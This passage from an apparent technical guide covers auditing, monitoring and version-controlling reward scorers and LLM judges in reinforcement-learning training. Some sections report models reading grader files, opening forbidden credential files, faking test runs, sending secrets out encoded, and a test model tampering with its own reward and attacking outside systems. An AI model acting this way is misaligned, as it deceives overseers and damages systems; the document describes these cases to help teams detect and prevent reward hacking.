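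Accuracy also doesn't measure weaknesses that a policy could exploit. MiniMax-M2.7, the most accurate judge on the broader benchmark, changed 14.7% of its verdicts on the adversarial benchmark when the two answers swapped places. The MiniMax judges had a measured bias of about 13% towards answers padded with empty text. A candidate should therefore grade each pair in both orders, and some answers with and without padding. Yang and colleagues also recommend logging how often the software fails to extract a verdict, since the default verdict recorded after a failure can look like a change in the judge.

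The responses in the test set need to be recent. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) sorted language models into a weak, mostly older group and a strong, mostly newer one. They trained judges on pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, from one group or the other. On mathematics problems, every judge trained on weak models' answers was less accurate on strong models' answers. Judges trained on strong models' answers were less accurate on weak models' answers in eight of nine cases, so the cause was the mismatch, not that strong answers are harder to grade.

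Retraining judges on strong answers raised their accuracy on those answers by up to 7.6 percentage points and lowered it little or not at all on weak ones. For two of the three judge models, further training of the old judge worked about as well as starting again. Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions absent from their training data, even when the answers came from the same models. An anchor set that never changes will therefore miss some of the accuracy a judge loses over time. At each replacement, a team can keep the old anchors for continuity and add new questions with labelled responses from the current policy.

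A judge that compares responses also needs a suitable reference model to compare them against. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call this model an anchor, though the term can also mean a set of graded responses. They compared 22 models using five judges and found that the choice of reference mattered at least as much as the choice of judge. Replacing the worst reference with the best raised the rank correlation with human preferences by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. When the judges compared every pair of models directly, the best judge's correlation was 0.18 higher than the worst judge's.

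The strongest and weakest models were the least informative references. Ten prompts and a few models were enough to identify these references, so a team can check its choice of reference before running a full test.

### From evaluation to training rewards

These four studies tested judges as evaluators, and none trained a policy on the judges' scores. Applying their results to training rewards is an inference, and the audit's thresholds may not be suitable for that use.

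Shifting every score by the same amount matters less in GRPO training than in evaluation, because GRPO removes a common offset. A loss of resolution could matter more in training. If 93% of scores share one value and the scores are independent, all eight scores will be identical in 56% of groups of eight responses, and GRPO can learn nothing from those groups. The real share could be higher because responses to the same prompt tend to be similar.

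The order check also has to change, because Zhang and Yang ranked different proposals against one another, whereas a training reward mainly has to rank different responses to the same prompt. An anchor set for training should therefore contain several responses per prompt, sampled from the current policy.

### Distances that ignore irrelevant differences

Two reward functions can give different numbers and still favour the same behaviour. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) introduced EPIC, a distance between reward functions that is unaffected by several such differences and needs no policy training. EPIC first removes potential shaping, which adds reward when an agent enters a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves, without changing the best policy. It then computes the correlation between the two adjusted rewards, which removes any constant offset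 or positive scale factor. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) calls EPIC a pseudometric because two different reward functions can have a distance of zero.

A simplified version works for scorers that give one number to a complete response. Subtract each scorer's average for each prompt from its scores on that prompt, compute the correlation $\rho$ between the two sets of results, and take

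$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance runs from 0 to 1. In the earlier three-response example, the old scores (0, 1, 2) are at distance 0 from both (5, 6, 7) and (0, 2, 4). Swapping the top two scores gives (0, 2, 1), which has a correlation of 0.5 with the old scores and a distance of 0.5 from them. Comparing averages had made this swap look like the smallest of the three changes.

Such a distance can be used to screen candidates or find near-duplicates with little computation. In Gleave and colleagues' experiments on simulated control tasks, a learned reward's distance from the true one predicted how well policies trained on it would perform, even in new environments.

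A small distance between two scorers is weaker evidence than a large one. Suppose a scorer gives 100 equally likely responses the scores 1 to 100, and its replacement swaps only the top two scores. The distance is about 0.002, but with a KL penalty of strength $\beta = 0.1$, nearly all of the target's probability moves from one response to the other. Ignoring scale is also risky when $\beta$ is fixed, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty.

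Later work found problems with EPIC. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC can evaluate a learned reward on inputs unlike its training data, where the reward's values are unreliable. For language models, comparing rewards only on responses that the current policy produces reduces this problem. *STARC* (2023) proves that, for any distance of EPIC's type, a short distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the range of returns that policies can achieve.

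### Why the more accurate scorer can train a worse policy

A candidate can pass all these checks and still train a policy poorly. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* compares two kinds of judges on pairs of stories, those that reason before giving a verdict and those that answer immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the immediate judge reached a higher peak rating from a separate, larger judge. Five of the eight differences remained clearly above zero when the comparisons were resampled.

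An earlier checkpoint of one reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, also trained a better policy than a later checkpoint with 82.3%. A team that always installs the most accurate checkpoint could therefore choose the worse scorer.

This evidence depends heavily on the judge that rated the policies. That judge also answered immediately, came from the same Qwen3 family, and had supplied the labels for training the smaller judges. When a different Qwen judge compared stories from two of the settings, it preferred the immediate judges' policies in only 42 of 80 cases. The two kinds of judge were also trained with different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause. A high rating didn't guarantee variety, since in one setting 94% of the stories from the immediate judge's best checkpoint began with the same line.

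Shang and colleagues provide a theoretical reason for the mismatch. In a simplified policy with independent responses, training changes the log-odds of response $y$ at a rate that depends on

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is its current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $V$ the policy's average reward. A common mediocre response can therefore gain ground faster than a rare excellent one.

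Suppose the policy gives an excellent response 1% of the time and a mediocre one 10% of the time, with rewards of 1 and 0.8, and everything else earns −1. The average reward is −0.80. Multiplying each response's probability by the difference between its reward and the average gives 0.018 for the excellent response and 0.16 for the mediocre one, almost nine times as large. If a scorer wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the values become 0.020 and −0.002, and training moves towards the excellent response. Shang and colleagues prove that with the accurate reward, the policy can stall on the mediocre response for an arbitrarily long time. An accuracy test would penalise the second scorer for the error that prevents this stall.

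They also trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, running each combination three times. Neither ordinary accuracy nor their improved versions of it correlated above 0.4 with the gain in quality, and some correlations were negative. They measured quality with another reward model, but report similar trends with a GPT judge. One improved version ignores a wrong ranking if every rejected response scores below the policy's current average, since training is unlikely to reinforce those responses.

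The same effect can make a seemingly harmless change to grading code a mistake. In another experiment, Shang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could leave the policy satisfying only the easy one, while rewarding only complete success could teach both. If the policy already met the two constraints at similar rates, it usually learned well under either scheme. A scorer's usefulness therefore depends on the checkpoint it will be used to train.

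### A short trial run

Because a scorer's value depends on the policy and the algorithm, the last test before a switch should be a small amount of real training. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) provide a template in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. They trained copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics for 100 GRPO steps, changing only the reward. They compared two LLM judges with a random reward as a floor and the answer key as a ceiling. They then evaluated the policies on a test that the judges did not grade.

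| Reward | Accuracy on the test |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The random reward matters because some Qwen models improve under reinforcement learning even when the reward carries no information. Here it added only 0.6 points, so the policy had clearly learned something from both judges. The comparison between the judges was less conclusive. The calibrated judge, built by Agnihotri and Kapoor's company FuturixAI, had about half the other's calibration error on the policy's own responses. But the policy trained with it led by 1.3 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1 and only one training run per reward. Re-evaluating the same checkpoint could change the result by about a point.

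Their runs also logged whether each training response was correct, without using this in the reward. A team can do the same during a trial to see whether the scorer becomes less reliable as the policy changes. In a separate run on problems the model usually failed, the calibrated judge's estimated probability of correctness averaged 28%, but only 17% of answers were correct. Its calibration data had covered problems of mixed difficulty, so the fault appeared only when training moved to harder ones.

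The trial for a replacement scorer is the short-branch test described earlier, with a random-reward branch added. The scorer isn't ready to supply rewards if the policy trained on it does no better than the random-reward branch, or clearly worse than the policy trained on the old scorer. A good result is weaker evidence than a bad one, because exploits that emerge later in training won't have appeared yet. A trial can also be too short to show a benefit. On the hard problems, the policy was still at its starting accuracy after 25 steps and had gained 1.9 points by step 50.

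## Detecting unannounced scorer changes during a run

Audits and trial runs test a scorer before a planned switch, but a scorer can also change mid-run without anyone on the team deciding to change it. The policy then trains on a new reward signal while the logs still show the old version's name.

### How a scorer changes without a decision

Many teams use an LLM judge hosted by a provider, which controls the weights. Google's release notes for the Gemini API list several cases where Google has switched an existing model name to a different model. Since 8 October 2026, requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash have gone to Gemini 3.6 Flash, and in March the Gemini 3 Pro preview name began to point to version 3.1. Google announced both changes, but a pipeline that keeps requesting the old name gets scores from a different model without any error message.

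Other changes are unannounced. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first token in each reply. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, but none on OpenAI's 19. The method can't distinguish new weights from a new system prompt, a compressed copy of the model or different hardware, and no provider confirmed a specific change. Zhang and Yang caution that pinning an API model to a dated snapshot does not guarantee frozen weights.

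Faults can also alter a judge. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing error in August 2025 that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the decline users were reporting.

The team can also change the scorer through its own code, by editing a prompt template or updating the parser that extracts the grade. In Zhu's *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, ChatGPT graded the same eight saved outputs under three versions of a judge. The first version failed all eight for bad structure, and the other two failed none. The average scores under the three versions were 0, 8 and 10 out of 10, respectively.

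However, a sudden change in results doesn't prove that the provider changed the model. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) had an agent adapt its prompting strategy to verdicts from a dated snapshot of GPT-4o. In May, preferences learned on one kind of task carried over strongly to another in all eight runs. In June, the effect was zero in all eight runs, which Liu attributes to a silent update. But both batches went through a reseller, and the effect returned later in June when Liu used a different route, so the reseller may have been the cause.

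### Cheap checks on a hosted model

The one-letter test is cheap enough to run continuously, since hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the cheaper of two alternatives. In tests on small open models, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. But only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many model providers, returned the probabilities the test needs.

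*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes using only the text of the replies. The method searches for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for most likely first token. At a temperature of zero, a model may alternate between the two, and even a tiny change in its weights can break the tie, so that only one appears. The researchers found such prompts for most of the 131 endpoints they tested.

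Both tests can show that a hosted model has changed, but not whether it now grades differently. They also miss changes to the team's own prompt or parser. Detecting a change in grading requires rescoring responses with known correct grades.

### A fixed set of human-labelled anchors

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to detect unannounced scorer changes for a product in use. A cheap judge scores every response, and a stronger judge also scores about 30% of them. The main monitor raises an alarm if quality, as measured by the strong judge, falls below its usual level for any combination of topic and rubric. The fall could mean that the product has got worse or that the strong judge has become stricter.

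To separate the two, Li sets aside 200 responses with human marks before monitoring starts. At every fifth response in the stream, the current strong judge also rescores one of these anchors, chosen at random. The anchors and their human marks never change, so only a change in the judge can shift the average gap between its marks and the human ones. Li puts the gap on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$g = \frac{y - h + 1}{2}$$

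$y$ is the judge's mark and $h$ is the human mark, both between 0 and 1. The gap $g$ is 0.5 when the marks agree and lower when $y$ is below $h$. The baseline $q$ is the average of $g$ over all the anchors at the start. It doesn't have to be 0.5, because the method measures only movement away from $q$.

### Evidence that multiplies

Running an ordinary statistical test on the gap after every anchor produces false alarms, because each test is another chance to be wrong. The documentation of glide-py, a Python library, warns that fixed-sample confidence intervals lose their guarantee once someone checks them repeatedly.

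Li instead treats evidence as the winnings of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets, at each anchor, that the judge has become harsher. The winnings after $n$ anchors are

$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} e_i, \qquad e_i = 1 + \lambda_i\,(q - g_i)$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet, chosen before the judge rescores anchor $i$. A second gambler bets on a more lenient judge, with the sign of $q - g_i$ reversed. If the judge hasn't changed, $q - g_i$ averages zero, so each multiplier averages 1 and no betting strategy makes a profit on average. Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, then limits the chance that the winnings ever reach a level $c$ to at most $1/c$, however long the game lasts.

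With $R$ rubrics and a permitted false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, the alarm sounds when any gambler reaches $2R/\alpha$. Li uses five rubrics and a rate of 10%, so there are ten gamblers and the threshold is 100. Each gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching it by luck, so the overall false-alarm rate is at most 10%, even if the team checks after every anchor.

Suppose marks come in steps of 0.25. The judge matches the human mark on half of the anchors, is one step too low on a quarter and one step too high on a quarter, so $q$ is 0.5. With $\lambda = 2$, a low mark multiplies the evidence by 1.25, a high mark multiplies it by 0.75, and a match leaves it unchanged. Then the provider installs a harsher model, which is one step too low on 50% of anchors, one step too high on 10% and matches on 40%. Ten anchors in these proportions multiply the evidence by $1.25^5 \times 0.75$, or 2.29.

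| Anchors scored | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical evidence, unchanged judge | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Typical evidence, harsher judge | 5.2 | 27 | 144 |

The evidence against the harsher judge passes 100 after about 56 anchors, or about 280 responses at one anchor for every five responses. The size of Li's bets depends on the average of the earlier gaps, so the bets stay small while nothing seems to have changed. This avoids most of the losses in the first row.

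### Blaming the system or the judge

Let $\tau_{\text{sys}}$ and $\tau_{\text{anc}}$ be the positions in the stream at which the main alarm and the anchor alarm first sound, with infinity standing for never. The verdict is

$$\begin{cases}\text{none} & \text{if neither alarm sounds}\\ \text{judge} & \text{if } \tau_{\text{anc}} \le \tau_{\text{sys}} + W\\ \text{system} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

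$W$, without a subscript, is a waiting period counted in responses. After a main alarm, the monitor waits $W$ responses for the anchors before attributing the alarm to the product.

The waiting period, $W$, matters because a harsher judge also lowers the product's scores and can set off the main alarm. If the main alarm goes off more than $W$ responses before the anchor alarm, the team will blame a healthy product. Li tested this with an artificial drop of 0.25 in the judge's marks and a waiting period of 50 responses. With 200 anchors and one rescored every five responses, the anchor alarm took a median of 120 responses to go off, and none of the 60 judge changes was wrongly blamed on the product (the verdict "system"). With 50 anchors and one rescored every 20 responses, the median rose to 420, and 48 of the 60 changes were wrongly blamed on the product.

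A more sensitive main monitor makes this mistake more likely because it reacts sooner to the judge's new scores. A longer waiting period makes the mistake less likely, but it also delays the verdict when the product really is at fault. It doesn't change the limit on false alarms from the anchors.

### Results on two kinds of judge change

Li simulated two realistic changes by rescoring stored responses. The first replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores on most rubrics, by up to 0.07. The second kept the same model but instructed it to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower mark when in doubt, which lowered the average score on four of five rubrics by 0.04 to 0.15. Each run had 1,200 responses, and the scorer changed after the first 300. Li then repeated everything on summaries of Reddit posts without retuning any setting.

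| | Assistant responses | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Version change detected | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 runs |
| Median delay, in responses | 498 | 555 |
| Stricter prompt correctly attributed | 110 of 120 runs | 120 of 120 runs |
| Median delay, in responses | 370 | 205 |
| False alarms with no change, anchor method | 3% | 3% |
| False alarms with no change, rolling z-test | 75% | 67% |

The stricter prompt is a harder test of attribution than the version change. The version change could hardly cause the monitor to wrongly attribute a scorer change to the product, because the main monitor reacts only to falling scores and the new judge was mostly more lenient. With the stricter prompt, the monitor made this error in 10 of the 120 runs on assistant responses at the reported waiting period of 300, and in 29 at a waiting period of 50. On summaries, the stricter prompt lowered scores by 0.10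 to 0.23, a larger shift than on assistant responses, which explains the faster alarm and perfect attribution.

The rolling z-test, which Li describes as the industry default, tests recent gaps at the 5% level after each anchor. In 16 of 60 runs on assistant responses, it raised an alarm before the judge changed. A classical detector, calibrated on separate unchanged streams, kept false alarms to 8% but detected the version change in only 8% of runs.

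The full set-up costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every response, or about 70% with the longest waiting period. The anchors account for 20 percentage points of that. A version that costs 21% as much as full scoring by the strong judge misses most declines in the product.

### What the anchors can miss

Checks that rescore few anchors miss subtle scorer changes. Li used 50 anchors, rescored one every 20 responses, and detected the version change in only 4 of 60 runs.

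The anchors also have to include the kind of response that the change affects. Li pools them across topics, so a judge that becomes stricter only on code moves the average gap in proportion to code's share of the anchors. If code makes up a tenth of the anchors, the average shift is a tenth of the shift on code, and detecting it takes roughly a hundred times as many anchors, because evidence grows with the square of a small shift. Separate bets for each topic would help, but they would raise the alarm threshold and leave fewer anchors for each bet.

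An average can also hide changes that cancel out, as in the Gemma upgrade that Zhang and Yang tested. A judge that began giving every response the same middling score could have an unchanged average gap even though it could no longer rank responses.

If a scorer has trained on the anchors and memorised their human marks, it may keep reproducing those marks after its grading of other responses has changed, in which case the alarm can fail to go off. tianpan.co's *The Eval Harness Whose Judge Model Was Upgraded Silently* (2026), a practitioner's post, advises keeping anchors out of the training data of any model the team builds. Li drew the anchors for assistant responses from HelpSteer2, a public dataset for training reward models, so the Gemini judges may have been trained on them.

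When the judge and the product change together, the verdict is "judge" by design, because a changed judge's scores can't reliably show whether the product changed. The team then has to check the product separately. The human standard can also change. If the team redefines "helpful", it must replace the old marks, even though the judge may still be the same.

### Using anchors in a training loop

Li monitored products, whose quality should stay steady. In training, the policy changes at every step and scores should rise, so a "system" verdict gives the team little information. A judge that becomes more lenient is especially easy to miss because higher scores look like progress. The anchor alarm detects shifts in either direction and can run without the main monitor.

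Delay still matters, because the policy trains on the altered rewards until the alarm goes off. A GRPO step with 64 prompts and eight responses per prompt uses 512 scores. If the pipeline rescores one anchor for every 50 responses, it rescores about ten per step, and the harsher judge in the worked example would set off the alarm after about six steps.

GRPO cancels any offset shared by all responses to a prompt, so better anchors for it would be pairs of responses to the same prompt with a known human preference. For each pair, $g$ is 1 if the scorer ranks the preferred response higher, 0 if it ranks it lower and 0.5 for a tie, and $q$ is the average of $g$ at the start. The betting formula works for any quantity between 0 and 1, so the false-alarm limit still applies. Li did not test this version.

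Planned scorer changes would also set off the alarm, so after each one the new version has to score every anchor to set a new baseline, and the evidence restarts at 1. Each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm, so ten versions with a 10% chance each could produce one false alarm on average. Limiting each version to a 1% chance keeps the total at 10% but raises the threshold from 100 to 1,000. Because the evidence accumulates by multiplication, reaching the higher threshold takes only about 50% more anchors.

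Bets based on the average of all past gaps would grow very slowly if the scorer changed after a long run. Li's streams included only 60 anchor scores before the change. After 6,000 anchor scores, another 60 would move the average by only about 1% of the shift. Basing bets on recent gaps would speed up detection, and the false-alarm limit would still hold because the method would choose each bet in advance.

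Frozen anchors don't measure how well an unchanged judge grades the current policy's responses. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) uses "judge drift" to mean that a judge agrees less with people as the responses change, whereas Li uses it to mean a change in the judge itself. Kleinkop and colleagues revised the judge's prompt using human marks on recent responses, up to six times in a stream of 500 conversation turns. These revisions could restore accuracy after a deliberate shift in the data, but no optimiser or schedule was best in every setting. In training, if the judge's agreement with people falls on newly labelled responses from the current policy but holds on the anchors, the likely cause is distribution shift.

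The anchors should pass through the same template, parser and servers as ordinary responses. In Anthropic's routing fault, follow-up requests tended to return to the same wrong server, so anchors sent over a separate connection could have reached unaffected servers while the reward requests did not. The alarm should also use raw scores, because a running normaliser changes as the policy's responses change.

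After an alarm, the team can find out when the scorer changed by using the current scorer to regrade saved responses from successive training steps. The new grades should match the recorded ones, apart from sampling noise, only for steps after the change.

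## Keeping reward signals under version control

Regrading saved responses can show when a scorer changed, but a team needs a full description of the earlier scorer to find out what changed or to undo the change. Software teams get such descriptions from version control, which keeps every past state of their code. A reward signal also depends on model weights, datasets, prompts and running statistics, many of which are stored outside the code repository.

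### What a scorer version has to fix

| Part of the scorer | What can go wrong if the record omits it |
|---|---|
| Model weights | A rerun under the same model name uses newer weights and ranks responses differently. |
| Tokenizer | A new tokenizer splits text into 20% more tokens, so a 30-token input limit starts to cut off responses that used to take 26 to 30. |
| Scorer inputs | The software passes the scorer text that it should not see, such as the policy's private reasoning. |
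| Judge prompt and rubric | Someone rewords an instruction, and the average grade moves although the policy hasn't changed. |
| Decoding settings | A lower limit on output length cuts the judge off before it gives a grade, and the pipeline records a zero. |
| Grading code and its packages | A package update changes which mathematical expressions count as equal. |
| Filters | The policy learns to produce responses that training discards, and nobody can tell from the rewards. |
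| Component weights | The total rises, and nobody knows whether a component score rose or only its weight. |
| Normalisation statistics | A restarted run loses its stored mean of 2 and standard deviation of 0.5, so a raw score of 3 becomes a reward of 3 instead of 2. |
| Preference data | The team finds a batch of corrupted labels but can't tell which reward models learned from it. |
| Annotation guidelines | Labels from before and after a rule change look like random disagreement between annotators. |
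| Behaviour specification | The team can't tell whether a new behaviour is a fault or the intended result. |

Several of these failures have happened. Jackson and colleagues found the filter problem in Cursor's handling of broken tool calls. Prompts and weights also interact, so the record has to include which prompt ran on which weights. Zhang and Yang found that the paraphrase that restored some of the spread in Mistral Small 3.2's scores had no effect on its predecessor's.

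One experiment by Yang and colleagues is inconclusive because the software did not log parsing failures. Pairs of judges debated for up to three rounds, and their final verdicts were as much as 31.7 percentage points more accurate than their opening ones. But when the software could not read a first-round verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A without saving the raw reply or noting the failure. The gain could therefore have come from the debate or from parsing errors in the first round, and determining which would require rerunning the experiment.

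The data entry matters for a similar reason. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) mentions an incident in which corrupted labels led an automatic prompt optimiser to remove correct compliance rules. Because the rules were text, a reader could compare the two prompts and restore the old one. A reward model trained on corrupted labels can't be compared with an earlier one by reading it, so the team has to know which batch of labels went into which model.

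Hosted fine-tuning services already pin some of the items on this list. OpenAI's *Graders* documents a configuration file that specifies a dated judge model, its prompt, its sampling settings and seed, and the formula that combines several scores. Grading code runs in a dated software image with 16 packages pinned to exact versions. Microsoft offers a comparable service with dated model versions and customer-defined graders. With either service, a team still needs its own record of why it chose the rubric, who labelled the data and which guidelines they followed.

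### An example version record

The recommended record below describes version 15 of a hypothetical reward for a customer-support model, with one scorer of each kind. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and any edit to the file changes the hash.

```
version:             support-reward-15
parent:              support-reward-14
change:              refund answers must state the deadline
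intended effect:     more refund answers give the deadline;
                     average length rises by less than 5%
behaviour spec:      support-spec, 2 November 2026

helpfulness          reward model, weight 0.5
  weights:           hash 41c7...
  tokenizer:         hash 9a02...
  preference data:   comparisons-31, hash d5e8...
  guidelines:        annotation-guide-7
  mean, spread:      1.20, 0.80

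accuracy             LLM judge, weight 0.4
  model, tokenizer:  27B judge, revision e83f...
  prompt, rubric:    hash 6b1d..., hash 02fa...
  decoding:          temperature 0, 800 tokens, seed 11
  inputs:            user's question, final answer only
  mean, spread:      0.60, 0.25

links                grading code, weight 0.1
  code, image:       commit 77ac..., hash c310...
  mean, spread:      0.90, 0.30

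filter:              drop answers that a server fault cut short
on scorer error:     leave the response out, record the reason
```

Changing any line creates a new version. Each record names its parent version, so a script can list the differences between any two versions. The means and standard deviations here stay fixed within a version. A pipeline with running statistics would put the update rule in the record and save the current values with each checkpoint.

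### What to log for each response

With the version named, an entry for a single response can be short:

```json
{
  "response": "r-0098213",
  "policy": "checkpoint-412, step 37",
  "scorer_version": "support-reward-15",
  "raw":      {"helpfulness": 1.80,  "accuracy": 0.75,  "links": 1},
  "weighted": {"helpfulness": 0.375, "accuracy": 0.240, "links": 0.033},
  "reward": 0.648,
  "filter": "kept",
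  "errors": [],
  "judge_output": "hash 7be1..."
}
```

For example, the accuracy component's raw score of 0.75 is 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, and multiplying 0.6 by the weight of 0.4 gives 0.240. Because the entry records the raw scores, the team can calculate the reward under any other set of weights without rerunning a scorer. The team also has to keep the response and the judge's full reply, which the entry identifies by number and hash.

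Published logs record similar fields. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about reinforcement learning on one or a few GPUs, logs the total reward, its components, the reward version and the parser version for every episode. In one run in the book, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and the total alone can't show which component drove such a climb. OpenAI's grader interface also returns component scores separately, with flags for parsing errors, refusals by the judge and server errors.

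Those flags matter because OpenAI's graders return 0 when a grade is non-numeric or the grading program crashes. Suppose all eight responses in a GRPO group are correct, but the grader fails on one. That response gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get 0.38, when all eight should have gotten zero, so training pushes the policy away from a correct answer. If the log records only the 0, a reader can't tell the grader failure from a real mistake.

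Logs also let developers search for loopholes during a run. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes audits carried out every one to three days during training, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions across 147 environments. The team looked for sessions with more than one final result, infinite or undefined rewards, and attempts to read the grader's files. It also looked for large clusters of sessions with exactly the same score, which usually mean that some constant answer earns that score. For the three best sessions in each environment, the team rebuilt the graded file from the edit history and checked what it did. It confirmed each finding on the raw event logs before acting.

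Some requirements concern how the policy does a task, so checking them takes more than a log of final results. In *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026), Claude models had to replace a leaked credential without opening other services' secrets. In 11 of 24 episodes, the model opened a forbidden file, which a grader that checks only the end state would miss. Ghosh's system records every command, network request and access to a forbidden file as it happens, with a cryptographic signature that exposes later edits. A separate program with no network connection then computes the reward from that record, so anyone who has the record can recompute it. A team that later adds a rule about conduct can rescore old episodes only if it kept a record of the actions.

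### Registries and release gates

For agents that use tools, the scorer usually comes as part of an environment, which bundles a task, a place to act and the grading code. A registry of environments therefore needs the same discipline as a registry of reward models. Ghosh gives every environment a version number, a changelog and a card listing its reward components and known limits. Each version must also pass a release gate, which requires honest solutions to score 1 and scripted cheats to score 0. The three published tasks share 4 honest solutions and 40 cheats, which include faked test runs and secrets sent out in encoded form. When someone finds a new loophole, it becomes another scripted cheat, and the repaired task gets a new version number and goes through the gate again. This keeps old cheats from returning unnoticed, though the gate can't catch a cheat that nobody has thought of.

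Faulty tasks can distort progress figures even if no policy exploits them. Before training a production coding agent, *Train What You Deploy* (2026) ran all 14,601 of its environment instances through the real execution system and marked 6.9% as invalid, mostly because they failed their own starting checks. It gave each fault a reason code and removed the instance from training instead of scoring it zero. If a policy solves 60% of the valid tasks, counting the invalid ones as failures lowers the average to 56%. Removing them halfway through a run would then raise the average by 4 points without any improvement in the policy.

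The largest published clean-up of this kind is Anthropic's. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company was producing environments faster than its reviewers could vet them. In April 2026, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software, required rewards and environments to follow an agreed specification, and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as loopholes, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Each repaired environment had to pass a new certification before training could use it again.

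Human reviewers still sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. A registry can guard against this by recording who dismissed each warning and why, so that someone can check the decision later. To see what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model tampered with its own reward function and attacked outside systems to complete tasks.

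### One upgrade from proposal to switch

Teams have published parts of a staged upgrade separately. The table below combines them into one sequence, and its last column shows which stages have a precedent. The example is version 15 of the support reward, and its figures are invented.

| Stage | What happens to version 15 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The author states the new rule, the expected change in behaviour and the limit on length. | Inferred |
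| Parallel scoring | Version 15 grades a sample of training responses, but only version 14's grades reach the optimiser. | Inferred |
| Acceptance test | Version 15 grades the anchor set, the honest solutions and the scripted cheats. | Audit by Zhang and Yang, release gate by Ghosh |
| Training branch | Short branches from checkpoint 412 train on each version. | Research experiments, and Meta's tests of other training changes |
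| Approval | Someone other than the author compares the results with the proposal. | Related to Anthropic's certification and OpenAI's promise to approve behaviour before each launch |
| Switch | Training saves checkpoint 412 and continues on version 15. | Inferred |
| Marked break | Charts end one line and start another. | Advice in *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* |

The proposal comes first because a team that writes down the intended effect after seeing the results can explain almost any result. During parallel scoring, each version scores the same groups of eight responses. Suppose the highest-scoring response differs in 12% of groups, and the team reads 100 of those groups. In 70 of them, version 15 gives the highest score to the answer that states the refund deadline, as intended. In the other 30, it gives the highest score to an answer that mentions refund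 deadlines in reply to a question about deliveries. The team narrows the rubric and repeats the stage.

The training branches then show what the policy learns from each version. Suppose the share of refund answers with a deadline rises from 61% to 88% with the new version, but only to 63% with the old one, and average length rises by 3% with the new version. This result meets the proposal's criteria. If length had risen by 20%, the approver would send the new version back, even if the average reward under that version had improved.

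The switch to a new scorer version should fall on a checkpoint boundary, so that all rewards between two saved checkpoints come from a single version. Half-graded groups, the normaliser and the critic have to move to the new version before training resumes.

*Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* recommends prohibiting the pooling of scores across judge versions. A chart that follows this rule breaks the line where the judge changes and labels each side with its version. The old scorer can keep grading a small sample for the next few checkpoints, without affecting training, so that the two lines overlap and their scores fill in the cross-scoring table.

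All this takes longer than the five hours Cursor can need to produce a checkpoint. A team working at that pace could still change its scorer less often than its policy, and reserve emergency patches for loopholes already causing damage. It could run the training branches for those patches after applying them.

### Why to make one change at a time

If version 15 also replaced the reward model and doubled the weight on links, comparing the branches would show whether the combined changes worked, but not which one to keep. *PROBE* (2026), which trains a model to test whether tool-using agents follow company policies, made both combined and separate changes to its rewards. The second version of its reward set-up added a new role prompt, 27 scenarios, three reward terms and longer conversations. Confusion about roles fell to 11%, but we can't tell which addition caused the drop. The team later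 varied a single reward weight and compared the results at the same training step on 50 held-out episodes. It also tested a version whose only change was to add diminishing returns to the second reward.

Ghosh's credential task includes an unusually clean comparison, although it changes the instructions instead of the reward. A control version adds one paragraph that repeats the rule about other services' files at the point where models tended to break it. Forbidden access fell from 11 of 24 episodes to none. Because the grading components, honest solutions and cheats stayed the same, the added paragraph is the likely cause.

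Sometimes changes have to be made together. A new behaviour specification may require new guidelines, labels and rubrics, and a replacement judge often needs a new prompt. The team can treat the bundle as one version and train branches that each leave out one change. For six changes, this takes eight branches per seed: the old version, the full bundle and six with one change missing. Testing every combination would take 64. Leaving one out measures what each change contributes in the presence of the others, which the team needs to know if it may have to withdraw just one. OpenAI's separate tests before the GPT-4o update didn't provide this information.

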